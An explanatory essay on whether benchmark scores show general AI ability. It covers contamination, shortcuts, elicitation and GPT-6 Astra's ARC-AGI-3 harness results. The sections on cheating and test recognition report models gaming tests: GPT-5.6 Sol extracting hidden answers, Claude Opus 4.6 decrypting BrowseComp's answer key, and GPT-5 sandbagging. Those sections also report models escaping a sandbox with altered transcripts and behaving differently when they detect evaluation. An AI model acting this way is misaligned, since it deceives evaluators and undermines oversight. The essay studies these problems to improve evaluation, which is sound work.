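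This is decent evidence that a model's score on one public benchmark helps predict its score on another, but much weaker evidence about tasks that have no benchmark. The scores come mostly from mathematics, coding, knowledge and the use of software tools, and the method can only predict scores on benchmarks already in the table. The error figure is also a median, so half of the errors are larger. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that running a benchmark can still reveal where a model fails and how it performs on new kinds of data.

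When scores on many tests correlate, the factor they share may not be an ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary correlate because both grow with age. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found model capabilities to be highly correlated with the amount of computation used in initial training. If bigger training runs raise every score together, the scores will correlate even if a model uses a separate method for each task. Factor analysis also relies on differences between those tested, so it will not reveal an ability that every model lacks. For the same reason, it does not reveal the ability to remember this morning in people, since nearly everyone has it.

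### A human test battery for machines

Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately, including those that examiners take for granted in people. Their definition of AGI specifies tasks for each narrow ability rather than a fixed set of questions. A tester might ask a model to find the odd one out among several pictures, infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses, or recall a conversation from the day before. They treat success on existing datasets as usually necessary but not sufficient, so mastering the printed examples does not show that a model has mastered the task.

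The totals of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5 come from these scores, each out of 10:

| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
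| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for retaining anything new. In a person, that combination would lead a doctor to check for brain damage. GPT-5 also scored zero for avoiding false recollections, and zero for inferring the sorting rule despite earning most of the other reasoning marks. An examiner who judged its memory from its mathematics score alone, as one would with a student, would have been badly wrong.

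Hendrycks and colleagues add that a strong ability can hide a weak one. A model that stores nothing can seem to remember if its software places long records of earlier work in its input, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and expect the first to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. Their judgment may be too harsh. A person with a poor memory may still get the work done by writing everything down, so whether the workaround counts against generality depends on whether the definition concerns results or underlying abilities. Aguilera Briones finds a related gap in the definition, which does not state whether a model may pass by answering prompts or has to act unprompted.

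Adding the component scores together loses much of the information. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points towards its total, and he doubts that a system that can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

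Nobody appears to have published scores on this battery for the models of 2026, but their results on ordinary benchmarks are still uneven. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam and 22.8% on the part of Agents' Last Exam that it answered itself. The model could be worse at one kind of task, or the second exam could just be harder for everybody, and only testing a human comparison group on both exams would show which. The article also describes a case in which an average hid a large drop in one subject. The testing company Vals AI let another model answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, and the pair scored 75.14% overall. Counting the refusals as failures lowered that score only to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

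### Explaining a concept and using it

Even within one component, a battery includes only a few examples, from which testers infer the rest. This works for people partly because they get things wrong in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to find the mistake.

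Mancoridis and colleagues give a formal condition for when passing a test shows understanding of a concept. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f$ that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. Let $F_h$ be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only by holding $f^*$. Good exams consist of keystones. If $F_l$, the set of interpretations that language models can have, is the same as $F_h$, these exams work for models too. But if $F_l$ contains wrong interpretations that people don't hold, a model can answer every keystone question correctly while $f \neq f^*$. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

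"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Seven models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model had defined correctly, it then had to judge whether examples were genuine, produce examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. Models got about 28% of the judgments wrong, where guessing would give 50%, and failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that the word did not rhyme.

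*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many students can recite a definition without being able to apply it, and that the experiment had no human comparison group. The lack of a comparison group is a serious gap because the argument depends on how people behave. Still, the post's author doubts that people would fail as often as 20 to 30% of the time. That range comes from halving all the published rates to undo a scaling step, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the judgment rates, so the other two rates remain at 40%. Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They simulated stricter keystones that also required several correct judgments, and found that passing these made a model only modestly more likely to get the next ten right.

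The researchers also checked whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no stable idea at all. They asked a model for an example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether the example fit. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03. By 2025, some models had nearly stopped contradicting themselves on this test. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another test, in which models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly and then graded their own answers.

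No repeat of the experiment on 2026 models seems to exist, and its rates should not be attached to GPT-6 Astra or its contemporaries. Work on neighbouring gaps gives a mixed picture:

- *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured how much grammatical knowledge a model holds without being able to express it in chat. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the gap fell from 0.228 in the smallest model to 0.038 in the largest for the languages with the most training data.
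- In *TempoBench* (2025), leading models traced the steps of a system with 75 to 96% accuracy. When they had to name the conditions that caused an outcome, at least a third of what they named did not belong, however long they were allowed to reason.
- *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that models tie abstract concepts to other words much more than people do, and that larger models were not noticeably closer to people. This makes it less likely that $F_l$ and $F_h$ coincide, though a concept with unusual associations may still be applied correctly.

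*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* tested AI systems on both prediction and explanation in invented universes. In five runs with an altered law of drag, the systems' predictions passed every time, but only one run found the right exponent. With an altered law of gravity, four out of five runs found roughly the right exponent, but only one passed the long-range prediction test. The experiment attempted only 23 of its 60 planned cells, so the proportions mean little, but the results do show that passing one kind of test does not guarantee passing the other.

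If someone repeated the potemkin experiment and found no errors, the result would be favorable evidence about the 32 concepts tested. Extending it to other concepts would still require inferring from a sample to a population.

### Tests closer to the work

One response is to test AI systems on real work instead of exams. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge designs several days of work for a candidate with an ordinary internet-connected computer. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional. Neither the machine nor the professional knows the task beforehand, so developers cannot tune a model to it.

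If general intelligence is defined by the ability to do work, testing a system on actual jobs removes most of the doubt about construct validity, because the test measures that ability directly. The sampling problem remains. If a system did ten different jobs without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate would still be 26%. Even that bound assumes the jobs were selected at random from an agreed list, whereas Ng lets a judge choose them. A judge who looks for weak spots will probably find more of them than a random draw would, but the result no longer estimates how often the system fails.

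In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) borrows methods that data scientists use before they deploy a model in a business. In out-of-time testing, developers train a system only on material from before a certain date, then ask it to produce work that people did later. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined existing research and needed no laboratory. In group testing, developers withhold a whole category, such as every text on a subject in one language, then ask the system to write a textbook on that subject in that language. Both methods require the system to go beyond its training data in a known direction, which is more informative than asking more questions of a familiar kind. However, an outsider cannot run these tests on a finished commercial model, because they require control over the training data.

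Reliability in use is a stricter requirement than a good average score. A system that fails on 1% of steps will finish a 100-step job without an error only 37% of the time. Hawkins also wants a system to recognize when it should not proceed. He suggests a simulated office where the rules in the job manual occasionally conflict, so that the right response is to request more information or refer the case to a manager. People can safely use a system that does this reliably with less evidence of generality, because it hands back some of the cases it cannot do, though this does not make it able to do them.

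Records from actual use would supply far more cases than any laboratory test. But they would cover only the work that customers were already willing to hand over, and they would miss any mistake that nobody noticed.

Deliberately changing the task and observing the effect reveals the most with few tests. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that a score cannot distinguish systems that reach the same result in different ways. They cite work on simulated walking robots in which a simple oscillator that ignored its sensors scored competitively with trained controllers. No number of further runs under the original conditions would have revealed the difference between them, but when researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse and the oscillator performed as before.

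A tester who suspects that the adding machine relies on a patchwork of partial rules can learn more from twenty sums with long carries than from thousands of random ones. Passing them counts against the patchwork explanation. A failure is also informative, but it doesn't prove that the machine lacks a general method, since people who know the column method lose track of long carries too. Cherep, Singh and Maes draw the same lesson from research on animals, where failure to detect a capacity has often reflected how researchers tested for it.

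The tester could write those twenty sums because the ways addition can go wrong are well known. But nobody has a complete list of what to vary when testing the ability to draft a contract or plan an experiment.

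## What besides general ability could explain a high or low score?

A right answer is evidence of an ability only if the ability produced it. The answer may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have guessed it from the wording of the question or found it in a file the examiner left accessible. Wrong answers can also mislead, because the examiner may have asked the question badly or marked good work as a failure.

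### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a bug that someone reported in one of 12 open-source projects and a programmer later fixed. A model gets the report and the faulty code, writes its own fix, and succeeds if the fixed code passes hidden automatic tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026, after the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two problems, one that makes scores too low and one that makes them too high.

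Faulty tests can lower a score by rejecting good work. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description had not requested. A system that failed all the faulty problems and solved all the others would score about 84%.

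The other reason is contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in the training data. The 12 projects are public, and many developers train on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a new setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than six months of progress at the top of the leaderboard. Not all of that is necessarily cheating by memory, since a programmer who knew the software well might remember the same setting. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sensibly counts earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets a system reach the score by some route other than the ability in question.

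OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. In one exchange, Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identifier and reproduced details of both the description and the repair, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. These responses are strong evidence that the models had seen those particular problems. They do not establish how many points the exposure added, and a model that recited nothing might still have benefited from it.

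OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, where its interrogation had found fewer and milder cases. OpenAI later audited that test and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

The obvious defence is to keep the questions private. Angulo and colleagues argue that this closes only one of five routes by which answers can reach a model:

| Route | What reaches the model | What blocks it |
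|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, perhaps reworded or translated | Keeping the test private |
| Derivative | The document from which someone wrote the question | Checking sources, or asking questions that combine several |
| Temporal | The later event that the question asks it to predict | Asking about events after the training data ends |
| Distributional | Many other questions built on the same pattern | Altering the questions or generating new ones |
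| Acquired | The answer, which it finds during the test | Isolating the system and reading its transcripts |

If someone writes a private medical genetics exam from published case reports, a model that trained on those reports can recall which gene went with which symptoms, even if nobody leaked the exam. Writing new questions helps only if the facts are also new, and even then the questions may follow a pattern the model learned in training. Angulo and colleagues cite work in which models that did well on new word problems often failed after researchers changed the names and numbers or added an irrelevant clause. They suggest that testers decide on such changes in advance and report scores for both the original and changed questions. A difference larger than chance would explain is evidence, though not proof, that the model relies on the pattern.

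Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, automated the writing of new questions with a program that generates coloured-grid puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC tests. The solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. They produced 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open-weight model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Requiring all ten makes lucky successes much less likely, but slips also lower the score sharply. A model that always found the right rule but had a one-in-ten chance of a mistake on each grid would complete only about 35% of the puzzles.

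Contamination is a bigger problem for claims of AGI than for comparisons between models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calibrated its method on 74 models that had received known amounts of contamination, then applied it to 47 public models. It found that contamination raised the public models' scores fairly evenly and seldom changed their order, so a customer choosing between two models can usually still rely on their ranking. But a claim of AGI compares a model with people or with a fixed threshold, and contamination raises the model's score without raising either of those.

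If developers disclosed their training data, anyone could search it for the questions and their sources, which would settle the direct cases and many of the derivative ones. Developers of closed models do not publish the data, and auditors rarely get to search it, even if they have the weights. Without the data, testers look for signs that a model was trained on a text, such as unusually high probabilities for its words. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) describes evaluations in which these signals were weak for modern models and sensitive to small changes in wording. Even a complete archive would leave the distributional cases open, because searching it would not show whether ten thousand similar questions taught the model a method or a template.

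### Shortcuts

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner. Hans was reacting to slight movements that people unintentionally made when the taps reached the right number. He was using a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure.

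*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports something similar in language models. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and they scored well on the standard test. The researchers suspected that the models were answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first, which is often correct. They therefore wrote pairs in which the second sentence reused the words but did not follow. For example, the models mostly judged that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". Those models are long obsolete, but the method is still useful. The same method would expose a faulty adding machine by giving it a few sums with long carries.

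In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images, and did not tell them that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal scores. They usually described the missing image confidently and in detail.

That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because part of any multiple-choice score is luck. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with the images and 48% without them, so it kept 63% of its score. Random guessing would give 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share kept to 45%. That is still a lot for an exam about pictures, especially as MMMU-Pro had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

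Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the published questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with every X-ray removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A system can therefore outperform radiologists on this benchmark without seeing the X-rays.

Testers with black-box access can detect this kind of shortcut by withholding the input that a question depends on, but the result can depend on whether they tell the model that the input is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its scores fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A tester who used that version of the check would have underestimated the problem. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three models without telling them that the images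 had been removed. Accuracy fell by as much as 60 percentage points on some tasks but barely moved on others. One model scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout.

Removing the compromised questions is harder than finding them. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On what remained of MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. This is probably because the filter keeps only questions where the text points to a wrong answer, so a model that still relies on the text does worse than chance. The filtered score is therefore too low to measure how well the model sees, and Asadi and colleagues warn against treating it as an absolute figure. The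 filter also changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks, so the finding that contamination rarely reorders leaderboards may not hold for shortcuts.

Models can take shortcuts even when no picture is missing. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models grid puzzles that an earlier team had designed to be easy for people, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. In text form, where numbers stand for colours, o3 scored 77%, against 73% for people who saw the puzzles as pictures. One puzzle calls for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right colour, but its stated rule was to find the least frequent numbers and take the second smallest. That rule would fail if someone renumbered the colours, because the numbers were arbitrary labels. Beger and colleagues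 found that the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

They do not call such rules wrong, since the rules fit all the examples the model received. The rules count against general ability if they fail elsewhere, which testers can check with further examples. Further examples can never rule out every shortcut, because nobody can list them all in advance, but looking inside the network might one day reveal the rule directly. *Mirage Probes* (2026) takes a step in this direction by examining whether a model's internal activity indicates that it is answering without really using the image it was given. But the study still labels its examples by comparing answers with and without the image.

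### Cheating on the task

Many current tests give a model a computer and a task, which creates opportunities that a written exam does not. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June 2026 while trying to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work.

METR has a collection of software tasks and, for each, an estimate of the time $t$ that a skilled person needs. There are over 100 of them, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and they take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. METR records which ones the model completes and fits a curve to the results:

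$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t = h$, the formula gives one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model runs, so the model may need only minutes for such a task.

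GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

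METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which in effect assumes that the model could not have done those tasks honestly. This gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes assumes that the model could have done the tasks honestly, and gives an estimate of more than 270 hours. METR also tried discarding the attempts, which gives about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

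The estimates differ so much because the horizon depends heavily on a small number of long tasks. If the model passes nearly all of them, the fitted curve stays above 50% across the range of the test, and the horizon has to be extrapolated. None of the tasks takes a person anywhere near 270 hours. Transformer notes that the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from several months earlier. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing systems.

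A model that tries to cheat on a task may still be able to do it properly. In a correction to its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes 11 problems from BrowseComp, a test in which models search the web for obscure facts, that a multi-agent version of the system had solved in unintended ways, for example by coming across leaked answers. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, the system solved eight of them properly, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Repeating the test with the loophole closed is better than any of METR's three scoring rules, because it tests whether the model can do the task instead of assuming an answer. However, repeating long tasks can take many hours of computing for each one. Testers can also close only the loopholes they have noticed, so if METR missed any cheating, even 11.3 hours is too high.

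For all of this, the tester needs complete records of what the system did and control over the environment, but doesn't need to see the weights. However, records can be unreliable. Angulo and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into other companies' systems, and an independent investigation found that the transcripts had been altered. They recommend monitoring the environment's boundary so that the evidence does not come only from the system under test.

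### Recognizing a test

Claude Opus 4.6 also worked out which test it was taking. According to The Decoder, the model went through a list of known benchmarks during one BrowseComp question and eliminated one after checking 122 of its questions. It then identified BrowseComp, found the decryption method and password in public code, and downloaded and decrypted all 1,266 answers. Recognizing the test led directly to cheating here, but it can also affect a score without any rule being broken, since a system might work more carefully or hold back when it detects an exam.

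The best-known evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The study compared an early and a late version of a model from a training run aimed only at improving its capabilities. Between the two versions, the share of test samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Experiments on o3 then established that reasoning that it was under evaluation made the model less likely to break rules covertly.

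This evidence is about conduct, so it doesn't show that recognising a test changes a model's score in mathematics. But the study does show that a system's behaviour in a test is not always a fair sample of its behaviour in use. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* directly concerns ability. It reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Researchers call this *sandbagging*, and it makes a score too low.

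More recent models are better at telling tests from real use, at least when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and genuine conversations. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen genuine conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best within that family. A model that can tell the difference when asked may never consider the question otherwise, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on how well models recognize tests unprompted than to an estimate of it. The figures also depend on the models answering honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test.

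A tester with black-box access can make a test look more like ordinary work and check whether the score changes. If it doesn't, and the disguise was good, the model's recognition of the test probably made little difference. The developer can also help by supplying records of real use for comparison. But test recognition is one of the few rival explanations for which access to the model's internals offers something that disclosure does not. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and in each case it could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers suppressed or strengthened the relevant activity, which changed how the models behaved. A tester who could do this to a commercial model could measure its performance with that activity suppressed,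 but nobody outside the company normally has the necessary access.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model's alignment. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model's output so often included references to being tested.

### Weak elicitation

o3 solved the grid puzzles well in text form, but when Beger and colleagues presented them as images, it got 5.6% right. When they let it write and run Python code, it got 29.2%. The model's weights and the underlying puzzles were the same in all these trials.

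Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Beger and colleagues found that models given abstract puzzles as images had trouble recognizing the size of the grid, which has little to do with abstract reasoning. A substantial share of the rules the models stated for the images captured the intended idea, even though the models struggled to apply them. Accuracy on the images therefore understated the models' grasp of the puzzles, and a tester who had used only images and no tools would have concluded that o3 was hopeless at them. On the text version, accuracy overstated the models' grasp.

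Small differences in wording can also affect scores. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, and that using a fixed set for every model lowered some results by up to 0.08. Even when two models are given the same prompt, the comparison may favour the model the prompt was written for. The effect was larger in the Turing-test results, which varied with the prompt, and in GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which varied with the harness.

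This makes it harder to prove that a system cannot do something than that it can. One honest success proves that success is possible, but a failure proves only that the tester did not obtain one with those prompts, tools and amount of computing. A critic who says that a model "cannot plan" because prompts failed goes beyond the evidence, just as a developer does by claiming generality from a good exam result. Opacity adds to the difficulty because nobody can read the procedure in the weights to check whether the model has the means to plan but is failing to use them.

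The asymmetry also lets a defender excuse any failure by saying that a better prompt would have worked. The remedy is for claims about ability to specify the effort made to elicit it. "The model fails with a thousand attempts, a code interpreter and a week of prompt-writing by specialists" is a serious negative result. Developers and researchers seldom give that information. When two independent coders applied Angulo and colleagues' checklist to documents that report benchmark results, they found elicitation budgets in only 13%. The coders often disagreed about how to apply the checklist, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be near half.

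Further training offers a stronger check than prompting. If a few examples raise a model's score enormously, the model probably had most of the ability already, because a few examples could hardly have taught it. This inference fails when there are many examples. The small model that "read" chest X-rays without seeing them had trained on questions from the same benchmark, and the training taught it a shortcut. Outsiders often cannot train a closed model, but the developer could tell them which prompts, tools and budgets produced its own best results. This would prevent many needlessly low scores, though no disclosure could rule out a better method.

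### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can sometimes read there which explanation is true. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered a software release, and Apollo Research's figures for test recognition come from the same kind of text. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning for its evaluation. In its account of the work with Apollo Research, OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on being able to read and trust what the models write.

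A model's reasoning is much better evidence when it mentions a remembered answer than when it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that a model mentions a remembered answer 20% of the time when it uses one, and never otherwise. A single mention then shows that the model used a remembered answer for that question. If the reasoning contains no mention, the odds that the model relied on memory fall by only a fifth, for example from 1:1 to 0.8:1. Reading the reasoning for a whole test is more informative. If the model had relied on memory for 30 questions, the probability of finding no mention would be $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.1%.

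That last step assumes that each question is a separate chance for the model's explanation to reveal its use of memory. The experiments with missing images show that this assumption can fail badly. Asadi and colleagues found that the models' explanations looked the same whether or not an image was present. When there was no image, the explanations described features of a picture that did not exist and derived the answer from them, without mentioning any reliance on the wording of the question. Reading more of these explanations would not help someone detect that reliance.

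Beger and colleagues report a more favourable result. In over 90% of the cases they examined, the model's grid matched the rule it had stated, whether the grid was right or wrong. The stated rules are therefore a reasonable guide to what the model will do on a similar puzzle. The model could still have composed them as a summary afterwards, since an explanation can agree with an answer without having produced it.

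Even sincere reasoning may be hard to use. Apollo Research reports that models sometimes wrote in jargon that seemed private, and that their reasoning could run for many pages without reaching a clear conclusion, so no single passage could count as the reason for an action. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. A tester learns more about such a system from withholding an image or closing a loophole than from reading its reasoning, because these checks compare the model's behavior under two conditions and don't depend on its explanations.

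## What did GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show?

In ARC Prize's tests on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry only its own visible notes from one request to the next, and up to 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved reasoning that the testers could not see. OpenAI used the higher figure in its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and wrote that the model "saturates" the test, meaning that it leaves almost no room for a better score.

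### A game without instructions

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on squares. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which shape they move or what counts as winning. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player had to learn in the earlier ones.

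*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes how its designers tried to keep out anything a player might have learned elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar objects, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". Apart from some easy opening levels, random button-pressing should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, which it calls semi-private because the games are sent to the companies' servers during a test and could leak.

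The human figures come from a test centre in San Francisco, where ten members of the public tried each candidate game once. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The launch slogan that humans score 100% (ARC Prize, 2026) therefore means only that each game can be finished by some people.

A model's score on a level depends on the human baseline, the median action count among the people who finished that level. If the baseline is $h$ actions and a model needs $a$, the model earns this share of the credit:

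$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model earns a small bonus for beating the baseline. One that uses twice as many actions earns 25%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at five times as many. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a model that matches the baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth gets 10/15, or about 67%.

An ordinary person would score well below 100% under this formula. Many people who finish a level use more actions than the baseline, and those who don't finish it score zero on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Even Astra's lower score may therefore be above the human average.

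That comparison is loose because Astra's 62.7% comes from the semi-private games, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. It described the public games as easier in its April paper but as harder in a November 2026 version of its testing policy. The scores of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fit the April account. With the same software around it, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

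ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that saturating the test would not prove that a system is AGI. Its paper describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, which needs new versions as that gap changes. According to TBPN Digest (2026), work on a fourth version had already begun in March, and the field could declare AGI once ARC Prize could find no more gaps to test. But the paper also says that the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence, so readers had some reason to think a top score meant AGI had arrived.

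### What each harness carried forward

Each move in ARC-AGI-3 is a separate request to the model, and the harness determines what that request contains. In the Standard harness, the model reasons privately and then writes a reply that ends with its move. The next request includes the reply but not the private reasoning, so the model can use the reply to leave itself notes. According to OpenAI, this harness also drops the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 squares, so at most 42 pictures fit.

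The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long tasks. In Astra's case it preserves a *hidden reasoning state*, which is intermediate reasoning that OpenAI stores and feeds back to the model without showing it to the tester. It also uses compaction, which summarizes older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness:

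| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

ARC Prize publishes single runs, not averages, and each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 percentage points. The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% is therefore less than one game and may be luck. The difference between the two harnesses is far too large to be luck. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it was also about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter and used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

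With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than Astra scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The result also makes it less clear why the Provider Adapter scores were higher. If "none" means what it seems to mean, that run had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game. But the table contains no run with only one of the two features switched on. Anyone with access to OpenAI's programming interface could try such a run on the public games.

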